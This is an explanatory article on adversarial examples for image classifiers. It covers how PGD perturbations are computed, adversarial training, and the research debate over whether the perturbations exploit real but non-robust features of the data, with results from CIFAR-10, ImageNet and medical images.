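# Adversarial features: do neural networks use information that people do not see?

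## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean for people not to see something?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model changes its answer but a person would not. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to a category. For example, a network that labels a photograph correctly may label it an ostrich after a change that looks to people like faint grain or is invisible to them. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation. Researchers have studied perturbations since 2013, partly because an attacker could use them against a security system and partly because they expose a gap between machine and human vision. Networks may have picked up real regularities in images that people overlook, or the perturbations may exploit accidents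 of training that correspond to nothing in the world.

### Classifiers and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten categories such as frog, ship and truck, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255, so one brightness level becomes 1/255. The network passes these values through a series of layers, which combine them using adjustable numbers called weights. A layer's activations, the values it outputs for a given image, are its representation of that image. The last layer before the output matters most here because only a linear classifier follows it, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out.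 The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each category and chooses the category with the highest sum.

Training sets a network's weights θ using a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute, in the same way, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value.

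The formal definition is short. In the version that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use, the altered image x + δ must lie within a distance ε of the original x, and the network must give it a different label. If any wrong label will do, the attack is untargeted. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and there are two common ways to measure it:

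- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is the overall length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 networks trained to resist attack, uses typical budgets: L∞ of 8/255 or L2 of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and L∞ of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For CIFAR-10, the L∞ budget lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values by eight levels each, a perturbation of length 1.74, which is more than three times what the L2 budget allows. The L2 budget would instead let the attacker move a single value by 127 levels. Neither formula includes a measure of human perception, so the only link to what people see is the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows.

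### How to find a perturbation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested what most people in computer vision took for granted, that an image very close to a correctly classified one will get the same label. They used a targeted attack, in which they picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. A general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS balanced the size of the change against the loss for the wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to classify randomly chosen photographs of all sorts as ostriches.

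Random noise reduced accuracy much less. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

The same experiments showed that a perturbation made for one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a smaller, separately trained network 20.3% of the time, whereas larger random noise never fooled the smaller network. Transfer was uneven, since digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. It also occurred between networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on separate halves of the data, which is hard to explain if each network simply has its own random flaws.

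Most researchers now use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here is how it runs with the CIFAR-10 settings (ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, ten steps) from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

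1. Add a random amount, between −8/255 and +8/255, to every value of the original image.
2. Run the network on the result and compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises.
3. Discard the size of each entry of the gradient, keep its sign, and move each value two levels in that direction.
4. Project (the Π in the formula): pull back any value that has strayed more than eight levels from the original, or outside the range from black to white.
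5. Return to step 2 until ten rounds are complete.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full size ε, without the random start. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it to replace the previous year's optimiser with a method that needs less computation.

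Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly identical, even though the perturbations lay far apart and almost at right angles to one another. So for a given image and network, a great many different perturbations work about equally well.

An ordinary network has almost no resistance to this kind of search. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD. The network's accuracy fell from 91.67% to 39.15% when the attacks could change each value by at most one brightness level, to 6.46% at two levels, and to zero at eight.

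### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with the simplest classifier there is. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let the image have 3,072 values and let every weight be +1 or −1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 raises each value whose weight is +1 and lowers each value whose weight is −1 (leaving aside pixels already at black or white). Every change now pushes the score the same way, and it rises by

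(8/255) × 3,072 ≈ 96.

Next, let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down. By either measure this perturbation is exactly as large as the aligned one: every value moves by eight levels, and the overall length is 1.74. But the pushes mostly cancel. On average they sum to zero, and the typical size of the change in score is

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.7.

The aligned perturbation changes the score about 55 times as much as the random one, and the two differ only in direction. If pixel values varied independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would vary by about 14. Real pixels do not vary independently, so this is only a rough guide, but a change of 96 in the score would usually outweigh the effect of the picture itself, and a change of 1.7 would seldom matter.

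The advantage grows with the size of the image. With n values and weights of average size m, the aligned change is εmn, while the random change grows only with the square root of n. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the ratio is nearly 390. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The model responds to the signal that matches its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals.

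The linear explanation fits deep networks less well, because a deep network is not one weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks made up of many linear pieces. The straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart crosses many of these pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction does, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the image. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image, which would be impossible in a truly linear model. Small changes probably still add up across many dimensions, since neighbouring pieces can have similar gradients, but the linear example is at best a first approximation of what happens inside a deep network.

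### Training against the attack

The main defence is adversarial training: attack the network while it is learning and teach it the right answers to the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems,

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates using the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network gets the perturbed images, with their correct labels, instead of the originals. Because this training changes the weights, the next round needs new perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as usual. The resulting model is robust only in a relative sense.

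Training on random noise protects a network from adversarial examples much less than training on adversarial examples does, as the linear example would predict. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random changes of size ε, it misread 86.2% of adversarial digits. A comparable network trained on fast-gradient-sign examples misread 17.9%.

On CIFAR-10, the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255. Perturbations made for an ordinarily trained copy of the network lowered the model's accuracy only to 86.0%, but perturbations made for another robust copy lowered it to 64.2%. This suggests that the two kinds of training leave networks sensitive to different patterns. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% on unaltered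 images and 73.71% under attack, and in April 2026 it still ranked first on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such defences.

Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture (the design of the network, not its weights), the robust model's accuracy was 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the data set and the budget. If the patterns that adversarial training suppresses were pure noise, suppressing them should not reduce accuracy. The drop is therefore evidence that the patterns help with classification, but it is weak evidence because robust training is also harder. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks, which learn the ordinary task well enough, learn nothing useful when trained against PGD.

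### Three things that "people do not see it" can mean

Researchers often call perturbations imperceptible. The word covers at least three different claims.

**The change may be too slight for a person to see, even when comparing the two pictures.** *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) formalizes this as a perceived distance between the images that falls below a threshold, which can differ from image to image. Nobody can compute that distance directly, and L∞ and L2 are only crude approximations of it. *RAID* (2025), a test set of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, therefore avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255.

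People can often see perturbations of 8/255, and sometimes of 4/255. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been tampered with. They flagged over 80% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which concerns perturbed photographs of faces, reports that volunteers failed to pick out the altered picture 65% of the time at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. Visibility also depends on the method of attack. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that interpret images and text together, people looking for tampering flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. A second test in the same study compared four attacks at 16/255 and asked participants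 to pick the half of the images that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another. Every image in that test was perturbed, so these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people detect them.

Some attacks do stay below the threshold, or close to it. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, Redgrave and Czajka's participants missed nearly all the altered bird images, while the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on the same collection fell from 73.72% to 0.15%.

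**People may notice the change but still identify the picture correctly.** For example, someone may see a blotchy texture over a picture of a bird, take it for poor compression, and still call it a bird. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between changes that people cannot detect and changes that only preserve the original's content. Its example of the second kind is a pirated boxing match altered to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Researchers can test this by asking people what is in the picture, and people mostly answer correctly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found relatively few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

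Some perturbations do change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study on images that had fooled their robust model, and estimate that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at 8/255. In the remaining tenth, the perturbation had changed what the tiny picture showed, so its original label no longer fitted. Those images are not adversarial examples by the definition given at the start, but the benchmarks still count them as failures of the network.

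**An adversarial change may slightly sway a person's judgement without the person noticing it.** Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one picture, each perturbed towards a different wrong category, and asked which looked more like a given category, such as a cat. With changes of at most two brightness levels, people chose the version perturbed towards that category 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

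Each of these claims needs its own evidence. People who cannot tell whether a picture has been altered may still favor one answer when forced to choose, while others may notice the alteration but ignore it when naming the object. Someone who names the object correctly may still be slightly biased by the perturbation, because the picture's real content outweighs such a faint influence in an ordinary naming task. Published claims that people "do not see" a perturbation often rest on only one of these tests, or on the size of ε alone.

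### Information, and who can read it

The weights in the linear example were arbitrary, so a perturbation aligned with them reflects only the weights. A trained network's weights come from data, so the patterns that change its answers might be real evidence about what images show, as common in pictures of cats as whiskers are. They might also be residue from one particular training run. Ilyas and colleagues trained a working classifier on images whose labels matched only the perturbations. This favours the first explanation, though it may not hold for every perturbation. The first question is therefore whether these patterns contain information about the categories. If they do, the second is which observers can read it. The answer may differ for a second network trained separately, a network with a different architecture, and a person.

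## Do adversarial perturbations carry real information about the data?

If adversarial examples exploit only flaws left by one training run, more data or better training should eventually remove them. If they exploit real evidence about what images show, they will remain, because the network relies on that evidence to classify. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call these two situations "World 1" and "World 2".

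We can distinguish World 1 from World 2 by training a second network on images in which only the perturbation agrees with the label. In World 1, that network should do no better than guessing on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran several versions of this experiment and found that at least part of the phenomenon belongs to World 2.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A measure of how furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is the sum of every third pixel value. They assume two categories, with a label y of +1 or −1, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data set. E stands for the average over the data.

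A feature is ρ-useful, for some number ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature agrees with the label on average. (If a feature disagrees on average, its negative −f is useful.)

A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows to every input:

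E[ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label within the allowed perturbation budget. Robustness depends on this budget, so a feature that is robust at an L2 budget of 0.25 may not be at 0.5. The definitions don't depend on what people can see, so people could in principle notice a non-robust feature and miss a robust one.

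In this framework, a classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training penalises a feature that the attacker can reverse, even if it predicts well on ordinary data.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose each picture has two measurements, A and B, that vary independently. A averages 1 in the +1 category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. B's values are small, but they hardly vary within a category, so B predicts the category much better. Its averages lie five standard deviations from the midpoint between the categories, while A's lie only two. A classifier using A alone would misclassify about one picture in 44, and one using B alone about one in 3.5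 million.

The maximum-likelihood classifier picks the category under which the measurements are more probable. Here that means multiplying each measurement by its average divided by its variance:

weight of A = 1 / 0.5² = 4

weight of B = 0.1 / 0.02² = 250

A typical picture from the +1 category (A = 1, B = 0.1) scores 4 + 25 = 29, which is positive and so correct. If an attacker lowers B by 0.2, the score becomes 4 − 25 = −21 and the answer is wrong. Lowering A by 0.2 instead would only reduce the score to 28.2.

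After rescaling, feature A is useful with ρ = 0.89 and feature B with ρ = 0.98. The worst perturbation within an L2 budget of 0.2 reduces ρ to 0.72 for A and to −0.98 for B. By the definitions, A is therefore robust at this budget and B is non-robust, even though B is the better predictor.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general form of this example, with any number of measurements and a covariance matrix Σ that holds their variances and the relations between them. The attacker and the classifier measure distance differently. For the attacker's budget, 0.2 is 0.2 in any direction. The classifier responds to distance relative to the spread of the data (the Mahalanobis distance), and by that measure a shift of 0.2 is 0.4 standard deviations in A but 10 in B. Their theorem ties adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch. If the attacker pays a price C for the size of the perturbation, the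 extra loss that an attack causes is

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

where d is the number of measurements, I the identity matrix, and tr the sum of the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, this is smallest when every direction has the same variance, so that the two ways of measuring distance agree up to a constant. With C = 5,000, the formula gives 3.00 for the variances of A and B. If A and B shared the same total variance equally, it would give 0.006.

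The number of training images does not appear in the formula. The classifier in this model has the true averages and variances, so its vulnerability cannot come from too little data or a poor fit.

The model also gives a reason for the loss of accuracy that robust networks show on ordinary images. Adversarial training leaves the averages unchanged and replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

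where 1/λ grows with the budget. This inflates small variances far more, in proportion, than large ones. Setting 1/λ to 0.01 cuts the weight of B from 250 to about 8, while the weight of A falls only from 4 to 3.7. The typical picture now scores 4.5, and it still scores 2.9 after the attacker lowers B by 0.2. But the classifier has given up most of its best evidence. It misjudges about one ordinary picture in 130, whereas the original classifier, using both features fully, misjudged one in 28 million.

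Robustness does not always require lower accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also give a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. A theorem about Gaussian measurements can show only that features like B are possible, so experiments are needed to determine whether photographs contain them.

### Training sets made by matching representations

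Nobody can list the features of a deep network and delete the fragile ones by hand. Ilyas and colleagues instead worked with the representation that the network bases its decision on, in the last layer before the output. They built a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows.

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, say of a ship, and record this robust network's representation of it.
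3. Pick another training image at random, say of a frog, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring its representation as close as possible to that of the ship.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label "ship".

The starting image is random, so anything in it that the robust network ignores is unrelated to the label. The features that still predict the label are, at least approximately, the ones the robust network uses. The group then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

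For comparison, they used the same procedure to build another set from an ordinary network's representations. Each adjusted image still looks mostly like its starting image, so a person would see, for example, a frog labelled "ship".

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images | Under attack, L2 0.25 | Under attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
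| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a network that resists small attacks moderately well. Only the images changed, so the training method alone can't explain why networks are vulnerable to these attacks. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the robustified images don't simply encode the weights of the network used to make them.

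However, the procedure lost much of the robustness, and little of it holds at larger perturbation budgets. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the procedure and measured 2.0% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

The last row of the table is more direct evidence of whether the patterns carry information. A network trained on pictures that mostly look mislabelled still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly. But the matching procedure doesn't limit how much the pixels may change, so we can conclude little from it about perturbations of limited size.

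### Training sets that look mislabelled

The group's main experiment does limit the size of each perturbation, to an L2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet cut down to nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The experimenters start with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. For every training image, they choose a target label and run a 100-step targeted PGD attack to make the network give that label. They then train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images, paired with their target labels, and test it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

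Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels in two ways. In the random-target set, each image gets a label drawn at random from all the categories, including its true one, so a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images keep their true label. Excluding the true category would make the labels depend on the visible content. In the fixed-shift set, each category takes the label of the next one. Every cat gets the label "deer", every bird gets the label "cat", and the last category takes the label of the first.

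| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed shift of labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. To check that the results did not hold only for one heavily used test set, the group also tried CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten categories. The random-target network scored 55% on it and the fixed-shift network scored 44%. Other laboratories have reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 with somewhat different numbers. Crawford and colleagues report 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the fixed shift.

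The fixed-shift result is lower than the random-target result, but it is stronger evidence. With random targets, the visible content of a picture does not predict its label, so the network can learn only from the perturbation, and even a faint signal there is useful. With the fixed shift, the visible content predicts the label perfectly. A network could fit the whole training set by learning rules such as labeling anything shaped like a bird "cat". On the test set, those rules would score close to zero, well below guessing. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied on the perturbations, even though it could have learned a simple visible rule that conflicted with them.

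Ilyas and colleagues tested how far the same network had also learned the visible rule. They scored it against shifted test labels, so that "cat" counted as correct for a bird. The network gave the shifted answer for 16.2% of the test images and the true answer for 43.7%.

They also ran a control in which the perturbations came from a robust network. Such perturbations rarely change that network's answer and should contain little of the fragile evidence. A new network trained on the fixed-shift set made with these perturbations gave the true answer only 5.8% of the time and the shifted answer 65.5% of the time. So networks learn the visible rule from wrongly labelled pictures when the perturbations don't contain more useful evidence.

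The example with features A and B works the same way. With only two categories, shifting every label by a fixed step swaps the two labels. If the attacker lowers B by 0.2 in a +1 picture, the picture enters the new training set with A = 1, B = −0.1 and the label −1. Maximum likelihood on this set gives A a weight of −4 and B a weight of 250. The new classifier treats A as evidence for the wrong label, but it still classifies a typical untouched +1 picture correctly, with a score of −4 + 25 = 21. The two kinds of feature are evidently much more evenly balanced in CIFAR-10.

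The fixed-shift result also rules out an explanation that the formal definitions leave open. Someone could build a "useful non-robust feature" by adding a robust, informative feature to a useless one that an attacker can easily change. The sum predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it, although all the information is in the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definitions allow this, but point out that such features could not produce the fixed-shift result. The attack would change only the useless part, so the informative part would still match the original class while the image carried the wrong label. A network trained on those images would then fail on ordinary ones.

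### Could faint visible cues explain the result?

A perturbation towards "cat" might contain a very weak version of something people would recognise, such as the outline of an ear. The new network could then be learning from ordinary robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the network's accuracy could come from such features.

Goh began with a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten categories. These ten sums are linear features, so simple algebra can prove them robust at an L2 budget of 0.25, whereas one could only test a deep network's robustness by attacking it. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the mislabelled sets, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-shift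 set.

Goh concludes that robust features account for at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy in the random-target experiment. However, the figure of 88 matches the Restricted ImageNet result, while Goh's test used CIFAR-10, where the corresponding accuracy is 63.3%. The 23.5 points are a larger share of that total, but guessing alone would yield 10 of them. The figure is a lower bound because the test used only ten weighted sums of pixels, which capture little of what is visible in a photograph. Robust features from a deep network might recover more.

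A control in the original paper supports the same conclusion. When Ilyas and colleagues made the random-target set with perturbations from a robust network, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy, which is hard to explain unless some robust evidence leaked into the images.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection for the random-target set and give a small example of how the leak arises. In it, a robust feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1. After random labelling, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack towards "cat" raises the feature by 0.1 in each of these pictures, so their average becomes 0.1. For pictures labelled "dog", the average becomes −0.1. A network can learn from this small difference, and the rule it learns is correct for ordinary cats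 and dogs.

Under the fixed shift, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the attack only moves the feature from −1 to −0.9, so a network that uses the feature will learn it backwards. Goh's measurement of 6.81% agrees with this, because it is below the 10% that guessing would give. Goh calls the fixed-shift results the firmer of the two and finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of their accuracy. The best single figure for what non-robust features can teach on CIFAR-10 is therefore 43.7%. The often-quoted 63.3% includes an unknown contribution from faint visible cues.

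*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features that people could identify and that match the new labels. This would partly explain why models can learn from the mislabelled sets. The proposal easily fits the random-target result. To explain the fixed-shift result, the hidden features would also have to outweigh features of the same kind that appear at full strength in the image itself, which seems unlikely for features that are robust in the formal sense.

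Eric Wallace raised a different concern, that the second network might merely copy the first one's behaviour. He showed that networks can learn from mislabelled images that contain no adversarial perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that copying would produce a good classifier only if the copied features were good for classification, and that this is consistent with their hypothesis that adversarial perturbations contain such features.

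Their claim is also narrower than the original paper's title suggests. They hold that some, but not all, adversarial examples work through useful features, and they accept Preetum Nakkiran's demonstration that some perturbations fool one network even though a new network learns nothing from them. They also think the architecture plays a part along with the data set, since some architectures may be unable to learn a given feature in the data. In their tests, the architectures that learned most from the fixed-shift set were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network.

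### How class information gets into a perturbation

The experiments show that perturbations contain information about the categories, but not how it gets there. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki gave the first mathematical account in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) and extended it later that year in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. Both papers study networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two categories.

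Such a network starts with random weights. Each step of training adds small multiples of the training images to the weights of the hidden layer, with signs that depend on the labels. An attacker who computes the gradient with respect to the pixels gets a combination of those same weights, and therefore a combination of training images. In the simplest case of the later theorem, the perturbation for an image x lies along the direction

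Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder,

where the sum runs over all the training images xₖ with their labels yₖ, and Φ is a positive number that is larger for training images similar to x. The remainder comes from the random starting weights and matters less as the images get larger and training gets longer. So a perturbation towards the +1 category is roughly a faint blend of all the +1 training images minus all the others. It may look like noise to a person, but it contains a summary of the training set.

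A faint blend can outweigh the picture it lies on when the network trains on many such images. The earlier work splits what the second network learns into a contribution from the mislabelled pictures and a contribution from the perturbations. With random labels, the pictures' contributions largely cancel, because similar pictures carry conflicting labels. The perturbations towards one category all point in nearly the same direction, so they accumulate. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images but closely resembles none, the pictures' contribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/N as the number of training images N grows, while the perturbations' contribution shrinks only as 1/√N. With enough images, the perturbations therefore determine the network's answer. The same effect occurs across pixels in the linear classifier, where aligned changes add up and random ones largely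 cancel.

These proofs cover a simple case. The earlier one requires training images that are nearly at right angles to one another, and perturbations that get smaller as the training set grows. The later one drops both conditions and allows any data distribution, but it needs a very wide hidden layer whose weights barely move during training. Neither covers the abstract features that deep networks compute, since the blends consist of raw pixels. The earlier work also leaves open whether the information in a perturbation is robust or non-robust. The proofs support the claim that perturbations contain information about the categories, but they do not show whether people could recognise it.

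Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to images of pure random noise, which have no visible content. They labelled each image with the class its perturbation targeted and trained new networks on the result. Though trained without any real images, these networks correctly classified between 28% and 33% of real handwritten digits and between 26% and 30% of small pictures of clothing. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, accuracy was at the level of guessing. The researchers suggest that noise and natural photographs may be too different for what a network learns on one to work on the other.

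When the perturbations were added to real pictures, the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with the fixed shift. On handwritten digits, accuracy with the fixed shift was 38.4% for L2 perturbations, 10.3% for L∞ perturbations, and 0.71% when the attack could change only a few pixels. The last score is so far below guessing that the network must have learned the visible, wrong rule. Digits have simple and very distinct shapes, so it isn't surprising that networks often relied on shape instead of the perturbations. How much non-robust features can contribute to a network's accuracy clearly depends on the images.

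### Medical images and altered conditions

Useful non-robust features occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The new networks beat guessing on all five. They reached 59.24% on microscope images of tissue, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50%. Mouton and colleagues did not run the fixed-shift version, so faint visible cues may account for part of these scores, as they do on CIFAR-10.

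They also tested the networks on images altered in ordinary ways, such as by blur, noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The comparison below is between a normally trained network, which can use every feature, and an adversarially trained one, which relies mainly on robust features.

| Images | Training | Unaltered test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue under the microscope | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
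| Tissue under the microscope | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The networks that had learned only from perturbations also did badly, scoring only slightly better than chance on every collection except the chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues attribute these losses to the networks' reliance on non-robust features. The corruptions in this test were artificial but not adversarial, and none of the networks had trained on them, so real differences between hospitals or scanners might do more or less damage. The patterns predict the category of new images from the same source, but blurring or recompressing a scan can destroy much of their value.

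## Are some adversarial examples only faults of a single network?

The fixed-shift experiment tested only the perturbations that ordinary PGD produces. A different search might find perturbations that contain no evidence about the categories and work only because of one network's particular weights. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that such perturbations exist and are easy to find.

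### Perturbations that fool only one network

Suppose PGD is pushing a picture of a dog towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient probably makes the picture a little bluer, and any network that has learned the same association will respond to the blue. Nakkiran's idea was to remove whatever other networks respond to and keep what is peculiar to the network under attack. The update rule becomes

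xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · [ ∇ₓ L(f, xₜ, target) + averageᵢ ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, xₜ, y) ] )

where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are other networks trained for the same task, and y is the true label. The term with f lowers that network's loss for the wrong label. The term with the fᵢ lowers the other networks' loss for the true label. The search therefore heads for an image that f calls a plane while the others go on calling it a dog.

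Nakkiran attacked a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10. The other networks were ten more ResNet18s that differed only in their random starting weights. To test transfer, Nakkiran used a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the search, and counted a perturbation as transferring only if this network gave the same wrong label. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The last two columns below show how often the resulting network gave the true label of an ordinary test image, and how often it gave the shifted label it would have learned from the visible content.

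| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | True label after fixed-shift training | Shifted label after fixed-shift training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

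The restriction barely reduces the attacker's success. With perturbations of up to 8/255, nearly every image has one that fools this network but not a new one. A new network trained on these perturbed images learns nothing about the categories from the perturbations, and instead learns the visible, wrong rule.

The results for ordinary PGD also support the 2019 account less than they first appear to. In the original experiment, at an L2 budget of 0.5, the new network gave the true label much more often than the shifted one (43.7% against 16.2%). Engstrom and colleagues cite this in their reply to Nakkiran as evidence that the perturbations outweigh the visible content. In Nakkiran's L∞ version, the network gave the shifted label more often (40.4% against 23.7%), so the visible content had more influence. The network still learned something from the perturbations, since one that had learned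 only the visible rule would score close to zero on true labels. Which of the two has more influence evidently depends on the attack.

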